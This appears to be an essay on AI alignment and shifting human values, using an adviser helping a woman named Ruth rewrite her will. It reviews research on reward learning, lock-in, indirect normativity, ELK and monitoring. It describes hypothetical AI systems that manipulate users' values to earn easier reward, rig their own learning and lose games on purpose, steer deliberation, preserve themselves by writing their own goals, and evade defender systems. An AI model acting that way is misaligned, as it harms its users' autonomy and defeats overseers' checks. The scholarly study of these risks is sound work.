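The system could use some other version of Bob as its reference point instead of his feelings at each moment. The table gives the main candidates. The plan has *n* steps, so θ₀ is Bob's state at the start and θₙ is his state at the end. *P*₀ is a probability calculated assuming the system does nothing, θ′ is an ideal state, and each Σ sums the scores over all steps.

| Who judges | What the system maximises | What it does to Bob |
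|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Σ *u*(θₜ, *a*ₜ) | Converts him, if *n* is more than 2 |
| Bob at the start | Σ *u*(θ₀, *a*ₜ) | Keeps him as it found him |
| Bob at the end | Σ *u*(θₙ, *a*ₜ) | Converts him |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | Σ Σ *P*₀(θₜ = θ) × *u*(θ, *a*ₜ), the inner sum being over every θ | Leaves him alone |
| An ideal Bob | Σ *u*(θ′, *a*ₜ) | Depends on who chose the ideal |
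| Every Bob the system could bring about | No single total; each of them must rate the plan at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone |

If the initial Bob is the judge, the system ignores his later opinions and so can't gain by making them easier to satisfy. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first interacts with him, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he drifts back to his old outlook. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him again every year doesn't necessarily help, because if the system has kept his outlook the same, he will probably give the same answer. Letting the initial self judge can also lead the system to change a person's values. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this initial ambition will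 push him into a life he comes to hate, and then keep him there.

For Ruth, this rule would mean treating the ten-year-old will as final. That would prevent a slanted adviser from influencing her decision, but it would also prevent her from changing the will in response to good arguments.

Letting the final self judge is appealing because people often see more clearly in hindsight. Standard training on human feedback comes close to this, because people rate an answer after reading it. However, the rule leaves the system completely free to influence people. Under this rule, the system converts Bob even in a single-step plan, because Bob approves afterwards. Ruth's satisfaction a month after her conversations is the same kind of judgement.

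Using the self that would have developed without the system as the reference point is a compromise, since it lets people change their minds but doesn't count changes the system causes. This works for Bob but not for Derek. Even without encouragement, he would have kept wanting to be a poet without becoming one, so the system still pushes him. The rule also excludes any improvement that people would need the system's help to achieve. A stricter version forbids the system to alter the natural course of a person's wants at all, which leaves it with nothing to do in most of the paper's examples. It also becomes harder over time to work out what a person would have thought without the system. Ruth without her adviser is fairly easy to imagine in the first year of such advisers. After twenty years, the friends, columnists and solicitors who would have influenced her instead will have been consulting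 AI systems themselves.

Carroll and colleagues list Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an appeal to a privileged ideal self. Such an appeal would be a good rule if we knew which state was ideal, but choosing one requires the kind of value judgement that the rule was supposed to settle. No real person can reach a state like that of Firth's ideal observer, so researchers can't put someone in that state and question them. And if the ideal state is the one that an idealised deliberation would produce, it can't serve as a reference point for checking such a deliberation.

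The last candidate is unanimity. The system may follow a plan only if every self it could bring about rates the plan at least as highly as inaction. Among those plans, it chooses one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. No possible self can complain that the system harmed her. Under this rule, Ruth's adviser could check whether a charity is a fraud, because the Ruth who gives most of her money away and the Ruth who gives "not much" would both want to know. It probably couldn't ask about the sick child, because one of them would regret what the question led to. In Bob's case the system can do nothing, because his original self objects to every exposure.

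Three of these rules can protect Bob as he is at the beginning. Carroll and colleagues show why choosing one of them does not solve the problem by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and lying on her sofa scrolling through her phone. A personal-trainer system can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores the nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores nudges at +100, including those she gets while tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two people alike. If it leaves Bob alone, it also leaves Diana on her sofa. Many people would want the system to respect Bob's first outlook and Diana's second, but no formula in the table can recommend both.

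The formulas might distinguish the two cases if the model included whatever makes them different, but someone must first decide what that is, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could collect every fact that matters. They also note that Diana may really want to be left in peace. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each rule can go wrong, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of which wish counts.

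### When a learner can choose what it learns

The dynamic-reward model assumes that the system already knows how each version of a person would score its actions. A real system has to learn this, and the way it learns can itself create an incentive. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn what to aim for while pursuing it.

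Their example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, asks one parent, and adopts whichever career that parent recommends. It is easier to do well at banking, so success is worth 10 by the banker's standard and only 1 by the doctor's. If the parents agree with each other but the child doesn't know which career they favour, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking reveals nothing. The child then chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and a child who wants a high score asks the mother.

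Armstrong and colleagues turn this contrast into two definitions. Let *w* be a possible state of the world, *h* the history of what the system has done and observed, and π its policy for choosing actions. The system is trying to learn the right scoring rule, *u*. Its learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed way of assigning scoring rules to worlds, independent of anything the system does, such that

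P(*u* | *h*) = Σ P(*u* | *w*) × P(*w* | *h*)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. In other words, the world determines the right answer, and the system's actions affect only how much it finds out.

For the weaker property, let *m*(*h*) be the average of all the scoring rules that the system considers possible after history *h*, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value

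Σ P(*h* | π) × *m*(*h*)

is the same for every policy π. A system in an unriggable process can't push what it will learn in a chosen direction on average. If some policies change the expected result, the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of each career is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't rig the result. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career. A chess program could exploit this kind of influence. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour it plays, and it is normally rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance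 that it will be rewarded if White wins is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The program still swaps the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Riggable processes can be worse. If asking the mother loses the child one point by either standard, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point it would get by asking the father. In one of the paper's simulations, both parents would say "doctor", and the learner knows it. Until it asks, it counts half of each career's score, so it avoids asking and goes straight for the banker's money. It values this result at 4.9 after deducting lost points, but by the standard it would have learned, the result is worth −0.1.

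An idealised deliberation has the same structure when the system that learns from the verdict also runs the conversation. Ruth's verdict corresponds to the parent's answer, and the adviser's choice of opening question corresponds to the choice of which parent to ask. Like parents who disagree, the twelve routes don't all lead to the same verdict. The process is therefore riggable, because an adviser that chooses among the routes deliberately can get the large bequest more often than one that picks at random.

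An adviser that had never met anyone like Ruth might not know where each question would lead her. Like the child who has no idea what either parent will say, it could affect the answer but not aim for a particular one. After thousands of conversations with similar people, it could predict the answers and so choose her conclusion, which would make the process riggable without any change in the rules. The same experience would also make the adviser better at helping people.

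Riggability gives the adviser an opportunity to steer Ruth's deliberation, but the adviser also needs an incentive, which could arise quite innocently. Suppose the developer tells the adviser to find out what Ruth wants and arrange it, then scores it on how well the arrangements go. A single transfer to a charity is easier to arrange than a division of property that her son, grandson and sister will all accept. The adviser can therefore expect a better score if it steers her towards the large bequest, just as it would by steering towards the banking career in the earlier example.

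Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any such process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells a machine to pursue whatever goal is written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what the envelope contained an hour ago, the machine can't affect the goal. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the machine can write its own goal. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the machine on, the machine gains nothing by writing in it. For Ruth, the equivalent would be the verdict she would have reached without the adviser. Using that verdict as the standard removes the adviser's incentive to influence her, but it also means the standard can't benefit from the adviser's help. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The developers would therefore have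 to define the whole procedure correctly in advance, although one reason for consulting people during the process is to correct the developers' mistakes.

### An adviser that keeps a record of its user

A company that sells personal AI advisers has to choose a reference point. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers advisers that aim to help each user live better by her own standards rather than promote a single creed. Such an adviser would model both the user as she is and the person she wants to be, and give advice that narrows the gap. But people's ideas of who they want to be also change. The adviser could "drop anchor" by holding on to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" by adapting to whatever values she now professes. Lang calls the difficulty of deciding between these the "Anchoring Problem".

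Lang imagines a user who has wanted to be a vegetarian. A generous host offers her a meat dish, and she asks the adviser what to do. The adviser reminds her of her aspiration, and she replies that she doesn't have it. The adviser's model of her may have been wrong from the start, or she may really have changed her mind. She may also still believe she shouldn't eat meat, but find this hard to live up to and have talked herself into denying it. These explanations can be hard to tell apart. Someone who abandons a moral theory because it demands too much may have found a flaw in it, or may be making an excuse for herself.

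Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and user must give each other reasons. The adviser might ask what the user felt when it made its suggestion, or whether she had managed an earlier aspiration that had seemed too demanding. It would ask for a better explanation of an abrupt, large and unexplained change than of a small one that was easy to understand. It wouldn't overrule her, but it also wouldn't revise its record merely because she told it to.

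This seems sensible for a tempting dinner, where the temptation comes from outside the conversation. It works less well when the adviser caused the change. Suppose that on the first evening Ruth would give 5% of her estate to the distant future, and that the figure rises by five percentage points on each of the next fourteen evenings, to 75%. An adviser that questions only sudden jumps, and updates its record every night, will never find anything to question. If it compared her answer with the first evening's record instead, it would notice the 70-point rise, but it would then have to judge a change it had helped produce. Ruth could explain the change very well, because the adviser had helped her put her reasons into words.

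Lang also suggests that discomfort may indicate weakness of will, and that feeling estranged from an old value may be a sign that one has really given it up. Ruth does feel estranged from "not much", but skilfully slanted guidance would have made her feel the same way.

Lang found it self-defeating to let Ruth choose the method by which the adviser judges changes in her values, even though this might seem fairer. If she later wanted to change the method, the adviser would have to use the old one to decide whether the change was genuine. If it accepted the new method, it would be abandoning the one that had justified doing so. The designers therefore have to commit to some theory of how people's values change, and Ruth can argue with her adviser about anything except its standard for deciding whether she has really changed her mind.

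### When the comparison group changes too

If Ruth's own records don't settle the matter, her friend might compare her verdict with what other people think. This helps only if neither the adviser nor others like it have already influenced them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI systems and their users could form a loop in which the systems learn from what people write, influence what people think, and then learn from what people write next. They hypothesise that this could eventually leave a whole population with false beliefs that are hard to correct with new evidence.

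In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement at every step and tells the system what she believes. The system combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, which the people take into account. They treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier reports, so they count the same evidence again each time it comes round. Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's, where a weight of 1 means as much as to one's own. The old evidence grows faster than it fades if

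(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and weights of 0.1, the left side is exactly 1, and beliefs still converge on the truth. With weights of 0.2, it is 4, so evidence that people have already counted quadruples on every round trip, while a new measurement carries no more weight than it did at the start. The group becomes certain of an estimate based mostly on its earliest measurements, and that estimate has zero chance of being exactly right.

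The theorem doesn't specify how wrong the group will be. If the early measurements were good, the estimate might be close, but later measurements can no longer correct it. The model also leaves out conversations between people and assumes that nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give a crowd's opinion less weight per person as the crowd grows, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold. Finally, the model assumes there is a true value that the group can get wrong. On the evidential reading, what Ruth owes future people might be such a value. On the constitutive reading, there may be nothing for people to get wrong, but they could still lose the differences of opinion that Ruth's friend wanted to use as a check.

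The researchers then ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played a supposedly expert authority that knew only what the 100 had told it. On each of four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. The result illustrates the mechanism, but the participants were language models following instructions about how far to trust the authority, and they never received new evidence about the topic.

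Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in the users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and it should start falling faster when a new version trained on more recent human data is released.

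The results were mixed. On the main measure, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. However, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could examine. When they analysed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures suggested less variety after an update, but only two results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because they couldn't rule out other causes. The measure also covers what people write about rather than what they believe, and people who all ask about the same election may still vote differently.

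These findings give some reason to watch for a feedback loop, but little reason to think one has already fixed anybody's values in place. The model is more useful for showing Ruth's friend what to check. If many people agree with Ruth, the friend should ask how many of them reached their view without an AI system that had learned from the others.

### Whether anyone ever had an untouched baseline

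Ruth's upbringing shaped her reference points as well as the way she reflects. Her old will follows her father's opinions about family property and uses her solicitor's standard wording. Lang answers worries about AI influence partly by pointing out that advertisers, political campaigns, friends and family already nudge us every day. If a reference point has to be free of all influence, nobody has ever had one for AI to take away.

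The objection is correct about history, but a useful reference point only needs to be free of the influence it is supposed to check. Ruth's father influenced her old will and her adviser did not, so the will can be used to check the adviser's influence on her, though not her father's.

Premise 6 of the argument against the test is that no uninfluenced record of the person's values remains for comparison. Read this way, it is false of Ruth and of most people who were adults before they began to use AI advisers. They have old letters, old wills and friends who remember their earlier views. But these records become less useful as they age. Ruth's old will, for example, doesn't show her views on charities that didn't exist ten years ago. For a grandchild who grew up with AI advisers, the premise could be nearly true, unless someone had deliberately kept the adviser out of some part of the grandchild's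 life.

The change is greater when one source reaches many people and also adapts to each. Earlier influences usually did only one of these. A national broadcaster reached millions, but everyone heard the same words, so critics could record a programme and argue about it. A persuasive friend could adapt every word to one person, but had only a few friends to practise on. An AI adviser can reach as many people as a broadcaster and adapt to each as closely as a friend.

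If half a town read one newspaper and the other half read its rival, a researcher could look for a slant by comparing the wills each group wrote. If 95% of the town uses the same AI adviser, the remaining 5% are a poor comparison group, because people who refuse to use AI probably differ from their neighbours in other ways. Two users also can't easily detect a slant by comparing what they heard. If the adviser asked Ruth about a sick child and her sister about a flooded farm, that might be because Ruth has a grandson and her sister has land, or because those questions were the most likely to move them.

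Lang expects many separate personal advisers to be safer than one central system. This would be true if the advisers had different biases, but a thousand advisers running on the same model might share the same ones.

Personalisation doesn't remove the possibility of lock-in either. Qiu and colleagues observe that today's language models learn mostly from all their users together, while recommender systems adapt to individuals. They argue that making language models more personal would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Under their own formula, lock-in seems harder to reach in the small ones, because with a single user the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so at least one of the two must trust the other more than itself. Most people would not easily meet that condition, but it is easier to meet when the user thinks the adviser is cleverer than she is and the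 adviser has learned to agree with her. Studies of recommender systems haven't settled how common echo chambers are, so it would be premature to assume that personal advisers will create them.

Since nobody's values are fixed or free of outside influence, it may be better to ask how a change came about than to look for the one self entitled to judge it. Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in values, and argues that AI systems must neither cause the illegitimate kind nor prevent the legitimate kind. The first requirement matters because a system that served only Bob's final self would convert him without restraint. The second is also needed, since a system that served only the initial self of a man brought up to despise his neighbours would help him go on despising them.

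Ammann has proposed telling the two kinds apart by how far the person determined the change herself. This can separate Diana from Bob, although their scores are identical. If Diana hired the trainer because she wanted someone to push her, and can dismiss it whenever she likes, then her new enthusiasm is partly her own doing, whereas Bob never asked anyone to make him a conspiracy theorist.

Ruth's case falls between theirs. She sought out the adviser, thought about its arguments, and could have stopped on any evening, but she didn't choose the questions. She directed much of the process if the adviser asked about the sick child because she had said she wanted to test her views on fairness, and much less if it asked because that question had led the most people to the large bequest. The transcript would look the same in both cases, and she couldn't use her old will or her memory to tell which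 had happened.

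## Protecting the deliberation from influence

If Ruth can't find out afterwards how the adviser chose its questions, she might do better to deliberate without it. She could spend a month thinking about her will in a cottage with a box of books and no internet connection, so that no AI system influenced her answer. But a month is short, and whoever chose the books would still influence her. Alignment researchers have considered leaving such deliberation to a hypothetical person with far more time and better equipment. They have also considered allowing only influences that a person has approved beforehand.

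### Centuries in a sealed room

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known proposal for isolation in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). The designers of an AI system would write down a mathematical model of one person's brain, and an imaginary environment in which that person could think with powerful resources. As the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes it, the person would reflect on the nature of the good for centuries and then produce a scoring rule. The AI system would aim to score well by that rule in the real world, whatever the rule turned out to be.

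This goal is definite even if nobody runs the deliberation. The blog post compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which fixes *n* exactly although nobody could count that far.

Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a system pursued it without further restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Because the goal is precise, critics can say exactly what would go wrong. The proposal also lets people who fear a catastrophe soon leave the philosophical questions to someone with more time.

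Premise 3 of the argument against the test doesn't hold for the sealed room, because an AI system that never enters the room can't choose the route. The designers choose it before the system is running. If they have no stake in the result, their choice is arbitrary, but premise 1 was convincing only about choices made by someone who does have a stake.

However, the designers would have to make many arbitrary choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the simulated person should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out, but people sympathise with the hungry partly because they know what hunger is like. The designers would also have to choose a setting, since some people think best on a walk and others lying face down on a couch. The post objects that each of these choices is a hidden decision about values, and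 that the proposal replaces the question of what is right with the question of how long to run the simulation. It allows that the person's views might eventually settle, or that the right answer might be so clear that nearly every careful thinker would find it. The designers' choices would then make no difference, but nobody could confirm this before relying on the result.

If one person deliberates on behalf of everybody, the choice of person is unlikely to be disinterested either.

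### What can get into the room

Anyone who had been deliberating for three hundred years without ageing would realise that her life was not ordinary. Vladimir Slepnev has pointed out that an idealised person might conclude that she was probably in a simulation, and that this could change how she behaved. Wei Dai has pointed out that she might act in her own interests rather than those of the person she was modelled on. After three centuries, Ruth's copy may care less about Ruth's estate than about whether she will be switched off, and she can write a goal that keeps her running.

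Sealing the room also doesn't stop its occupant from working out what others would do. Suppose she concludes that some powerful agent outside would cause great suffering unless she wrote a goal that suited it. She is then in the same position as if she had received a threat, even though no message has reached her. If the agent can predict that she would give in, it has a reason to make the threat. The comments under the LessWrong post *An argument against indirect normativity* discuss such blackmail. The post only hints at its argument, because the forum had banned the subject, but it reports that Christiano agreed the argument was serious.

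One commenter there replied that the occupants of the room could notice any problem that its critics can, and could refuse to bargain with anyone until they knew how to do it safely. Another said that blackmail threatens many other AI designs too. The danger is very speculative, and both replies have some merit. But the first works only if the occupants recognise the danger before their own reasoning exposes them to it, and nobody outside can warn them.

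The AI system must also predict what Ruth would conclude. Christiano hoped that if people can reason about the likely conclusion, an equally clever system can too, perhaps by watching people or asking them questions. A rough prediction might be enough to rule out killing everyone. But on what Ruth owes to people in 2300, the system's prediction would decide the answer, with no actual verdict to check it against. A biased prediction would do as much harm as a biased adviser. If the system questioned living people to make its prediction, it would again be choosing the questions.

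### Letting tomorrow's self decide

Nine years later, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, replaced the sealed room with a chain of people who live more or less normal lives. Their report, published by the Alignment Research Center, mainly looks for a way to train an AI system to answer questions honestly, including about things it represents internally that people can't see. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond, and people judge each of its plans by the camera footage it predicts. A plan that tampers with the camera can look perfect, but the system could hardly have predicted the footage without somehow representing the tampering. The report doesn't claim to have found a way to get honest answers. The chain of people is a sketch of how such answers, if we had them, could define a goal for a powerful AI system.

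For Ruth, it would work as follows.

1. The system considers various actions, such as locking her front door tonight or leaving it unlocked, and predicts the Ruth who would exist tomorrow after each.
2. Ruth asks plain questions about these possible Ruths, such as whether each one has eaten, and whether she is really there or only a picture on the camera. She then names the one she would most like to decide for her. She can name somebody else instead, for instance if she is about to die or thinks that person wiser.
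3. The system predicts whom that delegate would name, whom the next one would name, and so on through a long series.
4. It chooses tonight's action according to how much the last delegate would like it.

Ruth judges only the next day and leaves the question of what she owes to people in 2300 to people who have had longer to learn. The system needs to keep those people safe, gather money and influence that they can use in many ways, and wait for them to decide. It doesn't have to predict their answer in detail. In a later discussion, Christiano added that he wanted the delegates to be indistinguishable from real people, so that none would have reason to think she was a hypothetical person whose job was to choose an AI system's goal.

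The scheme also removes the incentive in Bob's case, where a recommender system could convert him to conspiracy theories and then please him. Christiano and colleagues want the person who evaluates a possible future to be someone other than the people living in it, so a system gains nothing by making those people easy to satisfy. Christiano has acknowledged, however, that a delegate who discovers an early mistake may keep quiet about it, because her own world would never come about if the system corrected the mistake.

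The report states several conditions. Keeping people safe and fairly happy must be relatively easy, even while the system pursues complicated plans on their behalf. People must accept that AI systems will mostly wait, and both the people and the systems must reason competently. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that small errors at each handover could add up. If each day carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious mistake, about two-thirds of thirty-year chains would contain at least one. They reply that everyone already lives this way, since today's choices affect what sort of person will be choosing tomorrow. This reply is fair, provided the AI system doesn't make any of the steps worse.

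Step 2 gives some reason to think it might. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, inspired by Christiano's earlier proposal, argues that an unrestricted search through possible futures will find terrible ones that meet whatever criteria people have set and win over anyone who inspects them. Suppose that one possible Ruth in 100,000 is a disaster but comes across better than all the others when questioned. If the system looks at ten candidates, there is a one-in-10,000 chance that it will find such a Ruth. If it looks at a million, it will almost certainly find at least one, and even if the answers are honest, the real Ruth will choose her unless she thinks of the right questions.

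### The advertisement

A daily check would also miss slow changes. Ruth could look at herself a day from now and see that she had eaten and that nobody had shot her, but not that a clever talker had shifted what she would eventually conclude. The honest question-answering that Christiano and colleagues hope for would not reveal this either, because it covers only what a person can already understand, and an influence that works in a way she can't follow would look to her like chance.

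The main example is a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible and chooses a ten-second advertisement to further that goal. Five years after seeing it, a man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. He has deliberated about this, with no apparent flaw in his deliberation. If his considered opinion is the standard, the advertisement was good for him.

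A person might approve of the paperclip outcome after seeing a particular advertisement. But before he saw it, he might have seen any of many advertisements, and he had no strong preference among them. The report proposes comparing the future selves who would have resulted. Almost all of them think the paperclip outcome is bad, and only the one who saw that advertisement approves of it.

Some invented numbers show how this could guide an AI system. Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements. The 999 selves who saw the others score the paperclip future at −10, and the remaining self scores it at +100. If the man who saw the advertisement is the judge, the score is +100. If the system averages over all the selves, the score is

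(999 × (−10) + 1 × 100) / 1,000 = −9.89

so it has a reason to keep the advertisement away from him. Nobody has to explain how the advertisement works, or even establish that it was manipulative. Unlike the rule that consults the self who would have developed without the system, the comparison doesn't pick out one history as the uninfluenced one.

The method relies on manipulation being rare. A ten-second film that turns a man into a paperclip enthusiast is unlikely to exist unless somebody searched for it. Comparing Ruth's twelve routes would likewise expose an adviser that persuaded her to leave everything to the adviser's owner, if only one route ended there. But it would not expose the adviser that favoured the large bequest, because nine of the routes lead to that verdict anyway. It would cast suspicion on the three that lead to "not much", although one of them might contain the best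 argument she could have heard.

Manipulation also stops being rare if several parties want the same thing. Suppose two companies both want the man to love paperclips, and each has an advertisement ready in case the other's fails. If the comparison varies only one company's choice, every self in it loves paperclips, so it has to vary both choices at once. The report accepts that a system would need to consider what its adversaries might have done differently, and that the system may not be able to work this out. The system would also have to be about as sophisticated as those adversaries.

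Another case in the report shows how the average can be wrong. Suppose that people can reason properly only in air close to what they evolved to breathe, and that slightly different air drives them mad too slowly for any observer to notice. A system that compared many possible atmospheres would find that most of them lead to madness, and would count the mad conclusions as correct. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the average only as a presumption, which can be overridden by, for instance, an argument that one situation is closest to the conditions in which people have always lived. They don't give the same weight to what would happen by default, because an adversary may have arranged it. This approach works well enough for air, but it is harder to say which conditions are normal for thinking about people three centuries away, since hardly anyone has done much of it.

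### Approving influences in advance

In an online discussion of the report, a commenter asked Christiano why the comparison wouldn't filter out good arguments along with bad ones, and he agreed that it would. If it worked, it would remove anything that greatly changed a person's values, unless she specifically wanted that kind of influence. If only one in a thousand of the friends Ruth might have made would have told her the argument that ought to change her mind, the comparison would treat that friend's argument the same way as the advertisement.

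So Ruth has to say which influences she wants. Christiano has suggested something like a whitelist of the influences people want to be open to. Ruth wouldn't need to recognise manipulation, because anything not on the list would be kept out. She also wouldn't need to see far ahead. Someone in 2028 would decide which influences would be good for her over the next year, and in 2029 she would decide about the year after, as the person she had become by then. People already make such choices when they join a reading group or stop speaking to a cousin.

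Dai has often objected that this may be hard to do. People develop their views largely through dealings with other people, and those dealings are partly competitive, so it is difficult to separate the social influence a person wants from manipulation that AI advisers make possible. Ruth would surely put her sister on the list, but her sister would like the money to stay in the family and has worked out what to say with an AI adviser of her own. By approving her sister, Ruth would also approve whatever that adviser wrote. She could ask her sister to speak only for herself, but her sister may not know which of her opinions came from the adviser. If Ruth excluded everyone who uses an AI system, she would be isolated again, as she was in the cottage.

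Christiano concedes the difficulty and offers no solution. He has mentioned that people could reflect separately until they were wise enough to judge who was safe, deal only with people they trust, or commit early to doing without powerful AI advisers, though he added that the time for such commitments was passing quickly. The whitelist seems more useful for things than for people. A book printed in 1990 may be wrong or biased, but nobody wrote it to influence Ruth, and its text won't change in response to her reactions. Old books are therefore fairly safe to approve, as long as an AI system doesn't choose which one she reads.

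### What isolation takes away

These safeguards all keep something out, but the test is meant to establish what Ruth would want if she were informed. In the cottage, she can't find out whether the charity still exists. In the sealed room, *E* contains only what the designers put there and what she can deduce from it. Unlimited computing power would let her work through every consequence of a population model, but not discover whether a particular waste site leaks. The designers could add a library, but their choice of books could also influence her deliberation.

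Some knowledge also comes only from experience. The writer Christopher Hitchens defended waterboarding as a method of interrogation, agreed to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. A supporter of isolation can reply that a person in the sealed room could choose such an experience too, and could wait until she was ready. But she might well skip it, and then decide about waterboarding for everyone else without knowing what it is like.

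On the evidential reading, one can compare the cost of isolation with its benefit. Suppose Ruth reaches the verdict that best reflects her values 60% of the time by herself, 85% of the time with a fair adviser, and 40% of the time with a slanted one. If *q* is the chance that her adviser is fair, she does better with it when

0.85*q* + 0.40(1 − *q*) > 0.60

which means when *q* is above about 44%. Isolation is therefore a poor choice unless she has real doubts about the adviser. The threshold also depends on the kind of question. When she can check an answer, as with the charity's accounts, a slanted adviser does less damage and isolation gains her little. When she can't, as with the importance of distance in time, a slanted adviser can do more harm and she has more reason to think alone. She might use the adviser for facts and keep it out of the rest, though this would protect her only in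 part. An adviser that supplies nothing but facts can still tell her about 8,000 deaths a year when it could have given her a one-in-a-million risk.

### Putting the question off

Ruth could also put off answering by placing the disputed £400,000 in a trust and instructing the trustees to decide in twenty years, when there may be AI advice that people have good reason to rely on. At 3% a year above inflation, the money would grow to about £720,000. Christiano and colleagues hope for something similar on a much larger scale. AI systems would look after the basics according to present moral views, and people would take as long as they needed to decide everything else.

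Waiting keeps both options open, but delay can do harm. Waste that leaks now will have spread by the time the trustees meet, and a grandson who could use the money at thirty will get it at fifty, if at all. People also disagree about what belongs among the basics. If sealing a waste site to protect people in 2300 counts as one, Ruth should pay for it now, but deciding whether it counts means deciding whether she owes those people anything, which is the question she was trying to postpone.

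It is also doubtful that people would wait. Those who let AI systems settle their aims at once might gain wealth and power while others were still thinking, which is why Christiano and colleagues make it a priority that cautious people can stay competitive. According to a comment under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a LessWrong post about another design for learning values, people's moral views seem to depend heavily on the contests for status they are in, and some of these contests make them want to freeze their views against further reflection. For example, someone whose friends admire her commitment to future generations would lose standing if she said she needed another twenty years to think about it.

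People who feel certain also see no reason to wait. On the first evening, Ruth thought it obvious that she owed the distant future "not much". Three weeks later, the opposite seemed just as obvious. She would have considered a delay only in between, when she was unsure. An adviser that makes people confident therefore makes them less likely to postpone a decision, whether or not it has led them to the right answer.

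A shorter delay is easier to ask for. Ruth could wait a year before signing anything and avoid the adviser until then. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than half of the effect of a single political conversation with GPT-4o had faded after a month. If Ruth's new view also faded, that would suggest it had depended on the conversations. If it lasted, she would learn less, because nobody knows how long the effect of three weeks of conversations persists.

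Another problem with the twenty-year trust is that its deed must say who decides that trustworthy help has arrived. If the trustees simply ask the AI systems of the day whether they can be trusted, the trustees will be relying on the kind of advice the delay was meant to protect them from.

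## Using other AI systems as a check

Ruth's trustees can't learn much by asking an AI system whether it is trustworthy, but they could use a second system to monitor it. Ruth could do the same now. According to premise 5 of the argument against the test, other people can't vet her adviser without relying on similar systems. That reliance matters less if similar systems can detect untrustworthy behaviour in one another.

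### A defender as clever as the attacker

Christiano defended this idea in an online exchange with Dai. He imagined a future in which automated systems read most messages before he does and tell him what effect each one is meant to have. He reasoned that manipulation requires prediction, so if a manipulator can tell that a message will probably get him to do something for reasons he wouldn't endorse, an equally capable defender can tell too, and can explain the trick or withhold the message. The defender has to guard every point an attacker might choose, but it also has some advantages. For example, senders might have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so failed attacks would cost them money. Christiano compared the problem to computer security and thought it might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though not especially hard in principle.

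Dai asked how this would stop a patient attacker. He imagined telling his own AI assistant to talk to Christiano in his name, perhaps for years, and to persuade Christiano of some moral theory without sending anything that looked hostile. Dai guessed that Christiano's system might model what the real Dai would say and flag anything unusual. But people do change their minds unexpectedly, so Dai's assistant would have to warn him that Christiano's system would flag a new opinion. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters let through. If the filters were bad, people might be unable to work together on better ones, because any offer of help could be another attack.

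Christiano replied that he would judge a message by its effects instead of modelling the sender. In his simple case, *X* is the verdict that Ruth would reach through ideal deliberation, *X*′ is the verdict she actually reaches, and *X*″ is the defender's best estimate of *X*, which the defender acts on. An attacker sends Ruth a message, *M*, to distort *X*′, hoping that this will also distort *X*″. Christiano claimed that if the defender knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push *X*″ in a direction the attacker can predict.

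The proof is short. Let *K* be what the defender knows before the message arrives, which includes everything the attacker knows. The defender's estimate is E(*X* | *K*) beforehand and E(*X* | *K*, *M*, *X*′) once it has seen the message and Ruth's response. Averaged over the responses she might give, the later estimate is

E[ E(*X* | *K*, *M*, *X*′) | *K*, *M* ] = E(*X* | *K*, *M*) = E(*X* | *K*)

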